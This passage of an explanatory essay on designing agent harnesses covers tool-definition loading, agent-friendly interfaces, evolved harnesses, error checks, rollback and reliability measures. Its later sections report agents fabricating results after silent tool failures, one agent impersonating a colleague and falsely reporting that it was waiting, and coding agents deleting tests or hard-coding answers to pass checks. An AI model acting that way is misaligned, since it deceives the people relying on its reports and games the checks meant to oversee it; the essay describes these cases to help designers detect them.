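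All of this advice comes from a developer's work on its own tools. Anthropic reports that tools it improved with Claude's help did better on held-out test tasks. But it changed many things at once, so the results don't show how much each piece of advice contributes.

### When to load the definitions

A harness usually sends every tool definition with every request to the model, so a long list uses many tokens. The server that Alier Forment and colleagues used had 44 tools. If each definition takes 200 tokens, a list of that length adds 8,800 tokens to each request, or 176,000 over a run of 20 requests.

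The harness could instead offer two tools, one to look up definitions and one to call a tool by name. If the agent needs three of the 44 tools, it looks up their definitions at the start, which adds one request. In this example, that request carries 3,000 tokens of other text, the two tools take 400 tokens and the three definitions take 600.

| | Full list | Loaded on demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
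| Two lookup tools | none | 400 × 21 = 8,400 |
| Other definitions | 8,800 × 20 = 176,000 | 600 × 20 = 12,000 |
| Extra request | none | 3,000 |
| Total input tokens | 176,000 | 23,400 |
| Cost in full-price tokens, with 90% off repeated input | 25,520 | 3,240 |

The discount makes the full list much cheaper, but the tool definitions still take up room in the context window. With only five tools, the full list would take 20,000 tokens, fewer than loading on demand would.

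Published savings can be larger. In an example from Anthropic, an agent cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000 by reading only the tool definitions it needs from files. *Code execution with MCP*, a comparison by the industry research firm AIMultiple, measured 771,000 input tokens with all definitions loaded and 165,000 when the model wrote code instead. The definitions shrank in the same proportion, from about 15,400 tokens per call to 3,300, so they probably account for most of the saving. Neither result shows that code is necessary, because a harness can also load definitions on demand for structured calls.

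Hermes, one of the harnesses that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, loads tool definitions on demand. It sent seven definitions per request, and its typical successful run with MCP used 70,836 input tokens, compared with 216,986 for four harnesses that sent the full list. On-demand loading doesn't explain the whole difference, because Hermes also used fewer tokens than three of those four when no MCP tools were attached.

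Loading on demand can also lower accuracy. Patel and colleagues compared models that had only the relevant tool definitions with models that had 128, most of them for unrelated tasks. With structured calls, average accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. When models had to find the definitions in files, it fell by 32 points, from 54% to 22%. Even with only the relevant tools, the file-based version scored 54% while structured calls scored 84%, so the way it presented the files may partly explain its low accuracy. The unrelated tools were also easier to ignore than overlapping ones would be.

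For a few dozen distinct tools, these results favour sending the full list if the model handles it well and the cost is acceptable. For longer lists, Anthropic suggests a search tool that can return names alone, names with descriptions or full definitions. Designers who use one should check the transcripts to see whether the agent finds the tools it needs, because if it misses the refund tool, it may conclude that it can't make refunds.

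## Rebuilding software for agents, by people and by agents

The refund tool in the previous section doesn't change the shop's own software. Suppose the admin page shows a confirmation for only two seconds. An agent that works from screenshots may miss it and refund the order again. A better tool description can't fix this, but a developer could make the page keep "Refunded 4.00" next to the order. Changing the software takes more work than wrapping it, though agents can now do some of that work.

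### Usability rules for agents

Designers often check an interface against the ten usability heuristics, a set of rules Jakob Nielsen developed in the 1990s. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, examined which of these rules also suit agents that operate software through its screen. Five carry over directly: consistency, efficient workflows, recognition instead of recall, error prevention, and help with diagnosing and recovering from errors. The other five can cause problems if designers apply them with only people in mind.

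| Rule | How it can fail an agent |
| --- | --- |
| Show the system's status | The status appears briefly, or only when the pointer is over it |
| Keep the design minimal | Icons without labels look alike |
| Match the real world | Pages turn with a swipe, like a book's, and the agent doesn't try one |
| Give users control and freedom | The way back is a hidden shortcut |
| Provide help and documentation | Finding the right help page makes a long task longer |

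Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore propose four additions:

- **A.** Keep important states visible and explicit.
- **B.** Keep layouts stable and controls consistent.
- **C.** Provide clear controls for going forward, going back and recovering at each step.
- **D.** Turn help text into procedures that an agent can find and carry out.

They tested these in UI-Verse, a set of simulated applications that includes a small word processor. The applications come in pairs with the same functions but different interfaces. The baseline follows Nielsen's rules, and the revised version adds one or all of the new rules. In one baseline, for example, the user rotates an image by dragging it, while the revised version has buttons for rotating and moving it. The table gives the share of tasks that three agents completed with each interface. Agent-S3 combines GPT-5.4-Mini for planning with a smaller model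 that locates things on the screen.

| Addition | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Agent-S3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 13% → 31% | 12% → 32% | 26% → 49% |
| B | 26% → 38% | 13% → 23% | 18% → 45% |
| C | 10% → 30% | 15% → 35% | 20% → 40% |
| D | 3% → 38% | 8% → 23% | 18% → 41% |
| All four | 13% → 59% | 12% → 54% | 21% → 61% |

These gains are large, but the researchers chose tasks that depend on the parts of the interface they had changed. The average gain across everything people do in a word processor would be smaller. The models are also small, and stronger ones may do better on the baseline.

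With addition A, reasoning failures rose from 15% to 33% of Qwen3-VL's runs, likely because runs that used to fail at an early click now got far enough to fail at planning.

To check whether the changes make the software worse for people, Liu, Wang and colleagues showed annotators six screenshots of each version and asked which was better in appearance, fluency, layout and overall usability. Most answers were ties, and for addition A a few annotators slightly preferred the revised version. This is reasonable evidence that the changes aren't ugly or confusing, but weaker evidence about usability, because the annotators judged screenshots instead of doing the tasks. An experienced user who lost a keyboard shortcut would notice only while working. Designers can avoid that loss by adding the explicit button and keeping the shortcut.

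### Old releases as a natural experiment

When researchers design both versions of an interface, they test their own ideas about what agents need. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) instead compared existing releases of desktop applications, which software companies and volunteers had built for human users. It used four releases each of Writer, Impress, Inkscape, Blender, QGIS and FreeCAD. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted the same 255 tasks in the same harness, and only the release changed. The agents wrote code against each release's programming interface instead of using its screen, and a script checked the file they saved. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts passed.

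The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application. If releases made no difference, that would happen about once in 4,096 times, or once in 64 if the two models always gave matching results. The mapping program QGIS improved the most, from 41% to 69% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 65% for Haiku. In one task, the agent had to colour countries by GDP in intervals of equal width. With QGIS 3.10, it had to build eleven intervals through a chain of poorly described calls, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that creates all the intervals from one width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

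However, the experiment can't control for what the models learned in training. A model that has mostly read code for recent releases may write calls that an old release doesn't support, even if the old release is well designed. Some of the gain could come from this mismatch.

Wu and colleagues identify three properties that make an interface easier for agents:

- **Discoverability.** The agent can find an operation, and learn what its arguments mean, from the running software. Function descriptions in QGIS grew by 20% on average between the oldest and newest releases.
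- **Granularity.** Operations match what users want to do, so a task takes fewer calls. The QGIS toolbox grew from 272 to 440 operations.
- **Observability.** The agent can read back whatever it can change. QGIS has a command that sets the angle of a fill pattern but no matching command that returns it.

The first two properties improved in several applications, but none of the releases fixed the third. How much each property contributed is less clear. In QGIS, Haiku used 30% fewer operations with the newest release but spent as many turns exploring as before. DeepSeek explored 31% less but used slightly more operations. Both models gained about 30 points, so neither measure explains the improvement for both.

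### Generating an interface from the running application

Wu and colleagues built ANIS, a program meant to give any installed application all three properties. It lists the application's operations by querying the running software and its menus. A language model writes a call for each operation, and ANIS executes the call, saves the file and reopens it. ANIS keeps only the commands whose effects are still present in the reopened file, and where possible it pairs each command that sets a value with one that reads it. It groups the commands by the object they act on, so an agent can browse a few summaries instead of loading thousands of descriptions.

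How much each command should do can be decided only after agents have used the interface. When the same sequence of commands occurs in at least three requests, a model checks whether those requests shared a goal. If they did, ANIS turns the sequence into a single command and tests it on a fresh copy of the file. In QGIS, ANIS combined five commands that create a print layout and add a map, legend, scale bar and title into one.

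On 368 tasks in eight applications, ANIS raised DeepSeek's success rate from 68.5% with the original programming interface to 72.3%, and to 74.5% with the combined commands. Haiku's rose from 61.4% to 64.9%, and then to 67.4%. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a gap on this many tasks has to reach nearly 5 points to count as more than chance. Only the full 6-point gains are that large, and they include the combined commands, which came from earlier solutions to the same tasks. When Wu and colleagues built the commands from 258 tasks and tested them on the other 110, DeepSeek solved 67 instead of 64, a difference that could easily be chance.

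The saving in tokens is much clearer, with DeepSeek's use falling from 84,400 to 21,200 per task. Supplying the official manuals had no similar effect, changing success by between −1.9 and +1.4 points across four models.

In two applications, FreeCAD and Blender, both models did worse with ANIS than with the original interface. DeepSeek completed 24 of 31 FreeCAD tasks, down from 30, and 16 of 35 Blender tasks (18 with the combined commands), down from 19. Operations in these applications often work only after other steps, such as drawing a linked sketch in FreeCAD, and ANIS had rejected some of these operations. A designer can guard against this by keeping the original interface as a fallback.

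Reading back results helped much more in some applications than in others. When Wu and colleagues told DeepSeek not to use the reading commands, its overall success fell by 12 points. Its success fell from 63.2% to 32.9% in the spreadsheet program Calc but didn't change in three other applications. In Blender, an agent that couldn't read a chair's starting direction turned it by 180 degrees and received a success message, but the chair still didn't face the table. Agents can still misjudge a result after reading it. In the study of old releases, agents had read the saved result back in 416 of the 581 runs where they wrongly reported success.

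### Agent S4

ANIS follows a procedure that people designed, but an agent can also decide for itself which operations it needs. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote to a library and reused them. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the whole interface, including what the agent observes.

Their system, Agent S4, has two agents, both running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The task agent does computer tasks. The meta-agent writes a repository for it, containing functions that the task agent can call and notes on when to use them. The task agent's model and harness stay fixed. The search on OSWorld V2, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, works like this:

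1. The task agent attempts 30 practice tasks and 15 validation tasks with a hand-written seed repository of 15 basic functions.
2. The search program draws two repositories at random from the population and makes the one with the higher validation score a parent.
3. The meta-agent reads the parent's code and the transcripts of its practice runs, looks for repeated work and missing operations, and edits a copy. In every other round the program picks two parents, and the meta-agent combines them.
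4. The task agent attempts both sets of tasks with the new repository, which joins the population whatever its score.
5. After 30 rounds, the program selects the repository with the best validation result.

The validation score of a repository R is its average over the n validation tasks,

F(R) = (1/n) · Σ v(R, xᵢ)

where v(R, xᵢ) is the score of the task agent on task xᵢ when it uses R. The meta-agent never receives the validation tasks, transcripts or scores. It can't write a function to fit one of them, but its repositories survive as parents only if they help on them. It also isn't told whether the practice runs succeeded, so it has to judge from the transcripts. Keeping weak repositories in the population lets the search return to them. In one run, the best partial score came in round 24 from combining repositories from rounds 2 and 6.

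In one benchmark task, an agent had to collect receipts and match them to card charges. An agent with a mouse, keyboard and screenshots opened emails one by one, clicked through download warnings and scrolled through the bank's page until step 111. An agent with an evolved repository instead called a function that requests data from inside the browser tab where the user is already logged in. It received the mailbox and bank records as text and finished this part of the task by step 47.

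Agashe and colleagues report that, with the evolved repository, the model solved 21.3% of OSWorld V2, 3.8 times what it solved with a fixed interface. On ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, a separate search raised the success rate from 41.4% to 58.6%.

| Setup, all with Qwen3.8-27B | OSWorld V2, of 108 | ScienceBoard, of 169 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse, keyboard and screenshots | 6 | 70 |
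| Code execution, no repository | 17 | not reported |
| Code execution and seed repository | 21 | 93 |
| Code execution and evolved repository | 23 | 99 |

Of the 17 extra tasks solved on OSWorld V2, 11 came from moving to a harness in which the model acts through code, four from the functions that people wrote, and two from evolution. The model solved 11 tasks with both the seed and evolved repositories, 10 only with the seed, and 12 only with the evolved version. By the paired formula from the section on finding failures, the difference of 1.9 points has a standard error of 4.3. The 3.8-fold gain is therefore strong evidence for letting this model run code, but very weak evidence for evolution.

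The final scores also include the 15 validation tasks used to select the repository. In another OSWorld V2 search, in which the meta-agent could test its code on a spare machine, the agent solved four of the validation tasks with the selected repository and one with the seed. Over all 108 tasks, it solved 21 with each. It earned more partial credit with the selected repository, 51.1% against 44.9%, so the repository may have helped it get further on tasks it didn't finish.

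Small validation sets make this kind of selection unreliable. On ScienceBoard, one repository scored 73% on its first evaluation, but its average fell to 60% after a second. The search re-tested its three best candidates every five rounds, which adds few evaluations and helps avoid choosing a candidate that scored well by luck. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports the same problem with four validation tasks. One harness raised the average score on them from 0.375 to 0.725, but the gain did not persist when the researchers ran it again on a larger pool.

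### Searching over whole harnesses

Other systems let an agent rewrite the harness itself, including its prompts, memory and control flow. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and transcripts of all earlier versions before proposing the next. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the resulting harness beat an earlier method by 7.7 points on text classification while using a quarter of the context tokens. In mathematics, it raised the scores of five models that the search had not used by an average of 4.7 points.

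An independent test found less transfer. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used the same method to optimise a harness for GPT-OSS-20B on three classification datasets, then tested it on three new ones. With one attempt per question, the optimised harness did slightly better than a simple baseline on two of the new datasets. With 64 attempts, it solved fewer questions than the baseline on all three, by 6 to 11 points.

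Kim and colleagues also found that their optimised harnesses mostly helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. On hard questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71% at least once in 128 attempts with the original harness and 71% to 73% with the optimised ones. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 78% with the original harness.

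In some cases, however, the optimised harness fetched information that the original never did. For a question about the producer of a film, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the producer's article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, and reached the article 125 times.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, searched for savings instead of higher scores. They started from Pi, an existing coding harness, and kept the benchmark EdgeBench out of the search. On its 51 public tasks, the new harness used 49% fewer tokens than Pi with GPT-5.6 Sol and cost a third less, but its average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. With Claude Opus 5, which the search had not used, it saved 45% of the tokens and again lost about 6% of the score. This is good evidence that the savings transfer to another model. (A second version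 scored 47.2, but the researchers picked it by its score on EdgeBench, so that result was not held out.)

### Separating real improvement from overfitting

An evolved harness can raise a benchmark score by exploiting quirks of the benchmark or by using more computation. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these effects with two extra tests. They remove the shortcuts they find in the evolved harness, and they give the original harness as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. The gain then splits into three parts:

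- overfitting = evolved score − evolved score without shortcuts
- extra computation = original score with matched computation − original score
- remainder = evolved score without shortcuts − original score with matched computation

Suppose a new harness raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 70%. Removing a list of memorised answers from the new harness lowers its rate to 58%, so 12 of the 30 points came from overfitting. Running the original harness several times raises its rate from 40% to 46%, so another 6 points came from extra computation. The real improvement is at most the remaining 12 points, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

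Ding and colleagues applied this to three search methods, including Meta-Harness, in 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The results varied a lot by benchmark. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, one harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, including a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, and solved every search task without calling the language model. On software repairs, most of the gain held up in the tests, but two of the harnesses with no detected overfitting did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

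A program that replaces the model can be a reasonable choice in a household that never changes, because it is predictable and takes little compute, but it fails when the tomatoes are moved. The 503 lines are therefore useful only if the agent's real tasks share the benchmark's regularities.

Running the same harness several times can also work better than evolving it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with simpler methods, giving each the same number of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Without access to the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2% across three models, and the evolved harness averaged 67.4%. Running the original harness five times and letting the model choose the best attempt gave 72.3%. Evolution did better in long games, where tasks are unfamiliar and feedback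 is detailed. Adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of evolution. Choosing among five attempts takes five runs for every new task, whereas a harness that really is better needs no extra runs once the search is over. The search therefore makes most sense for someone who will run many similar tasks.

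### Search costs and human review

The published costs per task usually leave out the search. For OSWorld V2, Agent S4 evaluated 31 repositories on 45 tasks each, or 1,395 runs. At $1.10 per benchmark task, those runs would cost about $1,500, not counting the meta-agent's own work. The seed repository cost almost the same per task, $1.11, so the search can't pay for itself through savings and has to be justified by the extra tasks solved.

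Liu, Ye and colleagues needed more than 3,000 runs to find their harness, but it saves about $8.70 per EdgeBench task with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run cost $5, the search would pay for itself after about 1,700 such tasks. ANIS took 17 to 36 hours to generate an interface for each application. Most of these searches also need an automatic way to score results, which many office tasks don't have. *HarnessFlow* (2026) states this requirement for its own method.

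These searches produce only text and code, which people can read, unlike changes to a model's weights. Kim and colleagues found out why their harness transferred badly by reading it. The harness chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For a set of bank customers' questions, it used a prompt written for legal cases, which can have several correct labels, so the model gave two answers to questions that have only one. The rule was a few lines of code that a reviewer could have found before deployment.

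The code gets harder to read as it grows. SoL-Pi added only four mechanisms, such as running a test in the same call as an edit, and a reviewer could examine each separately. The repository that Agent S4 evolved for ScienceBoard grew from 15 functions to 64. ANIS can produce thousands of commands for one application, so its users have to rely mostly on its automatic checks.

If an agent rebuilt the web shop's interface, the owner could keep every version in git and have a developer read each change before the agent uses it. The developer should look for product names or order numbers written into the code, which suggest overfitting, and for functions that can change data. For example, a function that sends refunds directly from a logged-in browser tab would skip the page where someone confirms the amount. A final test on orders from a later month, which were not used to build or select the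 interface, would show whether it also helps with new orders.

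## Catching errors before they spread

Even an agent with good tools and observations makes some mistakes, and these add up over a long task. Designers can build in checks so that the agent or the harness finds mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. When p is 99%, all the steps of a 100-step task succeed 37% of the time.

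Now add a check after each step that catches 90% of errors, followed by one retry that succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that a step ends correctly becomes

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.99891

and 0.99891¹⁰⁰ is about 90%. Most of the remaining failures come from errors that the check misses, so a better check would help more than a better retry. False alarms matter too. If the check also rejects 5% of correct steps, the retry sometimes replaces a good result with a bad one, and the figure drops to 85%.

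The calculation treats each retry as a fresh attempt, but an agent that misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again. If only half the retries succeed, 58% of runs finish correctly. Errors can also cause more errors. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that varied the number of mistakes in earlier outputs but kept the format of the history the same. Models were more accurate when the history contained fewer mistakes.

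Assuming that steps fail independently can also make the forecast too pessimistic. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of single subtasks. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which checked only the final result and the earlier results that later steps needed. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

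### Before an action takes effect

The earliest measure is to make malformed inputs impossible. The shop's refund tool could accept only an order number and one of that order's recorded discounts, then calculate the refund itself. The agent could no longer enter 400 instead of 4.00, but it could still refund order 821 instead of 812, because both are valid order numbers. Malformed calls may be only a small part of the problem, as they were in the failed runs that *AgentRx* examined.

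A check before execution compares a valid call with the current state. The harness could refuse a refund if the order had only one discount or has already had a refund. SWE-agent's syntax check does a similar job for code. *POLAR* (2026) checks a whole sequence of proposed calls against the current state, but it does not fully simulate the state those calls would produce, so it could miss a conflict that arises only after the first call. These checks catch violations of written rules. If no rule excludes loyalty credits from the discounts that can be refunded, the harness will let the agent refund one.

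### Looking at the result

An agent that works from screenshots may click a point and assume that the click worked. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, describe a set of desktop tools that separates choosing a target, acting on it and verifying the outcome:

1. **Observe.** The tools collect elements from the accessibility tree, text that they recognise on the screen and, where necessary, regions of the image. They merge these into a ranked list of targets, with each target's state, position and possible actions.
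2. **Ground.** The model picks a target from the list, such as an enabled "Send" button.
3. **Act.** If the button supports a native press action, the tools call it directly. Otherwise they click on the recognised text. For things like a video timeline, which offer neither, the agent falls back on vision.
4. **Verify.** After an action that changes something, the tools observe the screen again and look for evidence, such as a ticked box or a closed dialog. If the evidence is weak, they record that instead of treating the step as confirmed.

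With these tools, OpenAI's Codex solved 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks, up from 41.1%. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 150 tasks. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a gap on a set that size has to be at least about 8 points to be meaningful, so this 8.9-point gain is only just large enough. The gain was 10.0 points where applications supplied useful accessibility data and 5.6 points elsewhere, which is probably two extra tasks out of 36.

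On a smaller set of 96 tasks, four agents gained 2 to 11 points with Tactile. However, Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved with Tactile if any of three settings succeeded, including the agent without Tactile. The score therefore could not fall below the baseline, and the extra attempts alone would tend to raise it. Liu and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound. They did not test the verification stage separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

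An agent can catch actions that had no effect or the wrong one by checking the result, provided that the software displays the result and the agent uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

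Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, so a check at the end would come late. The study examined only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents used such evidence to rescue a run, and no human checked the language model's annotations.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another benchmark, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

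### Undoing an action

Reversible actions make it possible to undo mistakes that no check anticipated, if someone notices in time. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading an order, from those with an exact inverse and those that can't be reversed in any acceptable way. Sending an email belongs in the last group. A refund falls between the last two groups, because the shop can charge the customer again but the customer will still know about the refund.

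MCP has hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that they don't specify which operation would reverse an action, what the reversal would cost or how long it remains possible. A designer can add this information to the tool's description.

Many harnesses can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, but this doesn't undo effects elsewhere. Restoring the waiting agent's memory would have left its account with the wrong name. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a more expensive case, in which an agent transfers money and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model then repeats the call with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveys ensures that a call takes effect exactly once. In the shop, the harness could build the reference from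 the order and the discount, so that a repeated refund carries the same reference and the payment service can reject it.

A restored agent may also make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and that the agent would have repeated it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps information from the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can itself ask to go back, and must give a reason that it carries into the next attempt. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and few of those could undo effects outside the agent.

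### Tests the agent can run

A test checks behaviour instead of a single action. After editing pricing.py, the shop's agent could place a trial order with one discount and compare the total with the correct price. This would catch an edit that is valid code but calculates the wrong total. If the trial order went through the real checkout, it would also expose the second discount script, which a test of pricing.py alone would miss. Tests also need a known right answer, which a polite reply to a complaint doesn't have.

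### A million steps without an error

The models in the Apple study failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to solve it with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

The MAKER system uses a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Because no call receives the full history, the input doesn't get longer as the number of moves grows.

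For each move, the harness collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The table applies the formula to 20 disks.

| Lead required, k | 1 error in 1,000 answers | 1 error in 100 answers |
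| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

Ten times as many errors raises the required lead by only one vote. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost grows only slightly faster than the task. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of moves and chose k = 3, which required more than three million answers. They estimated that the more expensive models would have added thousands of dollars to the bill. By their formula, lengthening the subtasks to 1,000 moves per answer at a 1% error rate would cost over 10,000 times as much, because the model would almost never get all 1,000 right.

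Voting works only if the answers don't share the same mistakes. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 answers, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one move in the whole task. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when the harness accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so they discarded any answer that was too long or malformed and asked again. Repairing malformed output may hide a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

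Few real tasks divide this cleanly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a short text describes the whole state, and the harness can compare answers exactly. The researchers also supplied a strategy that allows only one correct move at each step, so they knew every correct move and could measure the error rate in advance. They leave tasks where the model must devise its own strategy to future work, and report only early experiments, on multiplying large numbers.

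When the shop's agent decides whether a loyalty credit counts as a discount, most of its votes may reflect the same misunderstanding. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes go to one answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%.

### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a randomly chosen task, whereas pass@k requires only one success in k runs. Two agents that each succeed in half of their runs can differ widely on pass^k. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves every task half the time, pass^5 is 50% for the first and 3% for the second. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs.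 With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is estimated at 56/120, or 47%.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with GPT-5 ten times on each of OSWorld's desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. Ambiguous instructions caused some of this inconsistency, so the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what would count as success.

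| Model | Average success, original | All three runs succeed, original | Average success, clarified | All three runs succeed, clarified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

The rewriting used information from the benchmark's scoring scripts, which ordinary users don't have, so a real agent would have to ask for it. Removing randomness from the model's output was less dependable. It made two smaller models more consistent and a third less consistent.

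*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses a wider set of twelve measures, covering consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rephrased requests, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how serious its violations are. Outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so this score should be read alongside the average success rate.

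Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Accuracy had risen much more than overall reliability, which barely improved on one of the benchmarks. The other benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, and each benchmark used a single harness, so a different harness might change the results. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1%.

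Repeated runs can also help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. In 2025, Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk per minute of human working time, based on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. He later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish such a decline. Suppose half the tasks at every length carry a 1% risk per step and half carry 10%. The risk within each task never changes, but the curve drops by 5.5% at the first step and by only 2.2% at the 21st, because few runs of the riskier tasks get that far.

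Running each task twice gives more information. If the risk is constant within each task, both runs should succeed about as often as a single run of a comparable task that is twice as long. For five frontier models in METR's earlier data, both runs succeeded more often than this. This is evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions about the tasks that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

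### Errors that tools add

Tools can also introduce errors. If the shop's order search times out but returns an empty list with the status "ok", the agent may report that no customer received a double discount. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Paturi, 2026) tested models on 1,024 requests where the tool never returned a usable result. When the tool reported an error, models never gave a dishonest answer, such as a value the tool had not returned. When it reported "ok" with a stale, damaged or missing value, models gave dishonest answers in up to 45.3% of cases.

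Agents are also worse at noticing failures that come without an error report. In the 1,920 trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they noticed 91.3% of failures that came with an error report but only 58.8% of wrong values in the correct format. Asking the model to check after every call did not close the gap. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials that had none. The gap may explain why Rabanser and colleagues found agents robust to faults, since faults such as a failed login usually come with an error report.

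The more direct remedy is to make the tool report what happened. The search could return "incomplete: 12,000 of 40,000 orders searched", so that the agent can't mistake an interrupted search for an empty result. A second model can also compare the agent's claims with the tools' actual output. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently making something up, and a monitor of this kind reduced that share. This check would not catch a tool that runs correctly on the wrong data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a percentage calculated with the wrong denominator, which an agent can detect only by checking the source.

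Screen data can go out of date while the model is still choosing an action. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), an agent had to click a moving balloon. It always succeeded when the screen stayed still until it acted. When the balloon moved at 4 pixels per second, the agent always missed, because it clicked where the balloon had been. Running the model again on a new screenshot also failed every time, since the balloon moved during the second call. When the harness kept the decision to click but updated the position just before clicking, every attempt succeeded. The same method worked when a banner pushed a button down the page. The method can't help when the right action has changed, and Chen and Wang had to write separate updating code for each kind of task.

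A harness can also compare screenshots just before a click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who alter the screen. It cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area have changed. A blinking cursor or a clock stays well below that limit, but a page with a video would exceed it constantly.

Finally, an agent can satisfy a check without doing the task. Wang and colleagues found agents that passed placeholders, such as a file path called "path_to_local_copy", to tools that then reported success. A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass could delete the test, or write a special case that returns the right total only for order 812. The agent can learn more about what the check accepts from each failed attempt, even if the model's weights don't change. A designer can keep the tests in files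 the agent can't edit and, after the agent finishes, run other tests on orders it has never seen. If the agent gets those results back and tries again, it can start fitting its work to those tests too.

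## Limiting what the agent can reach

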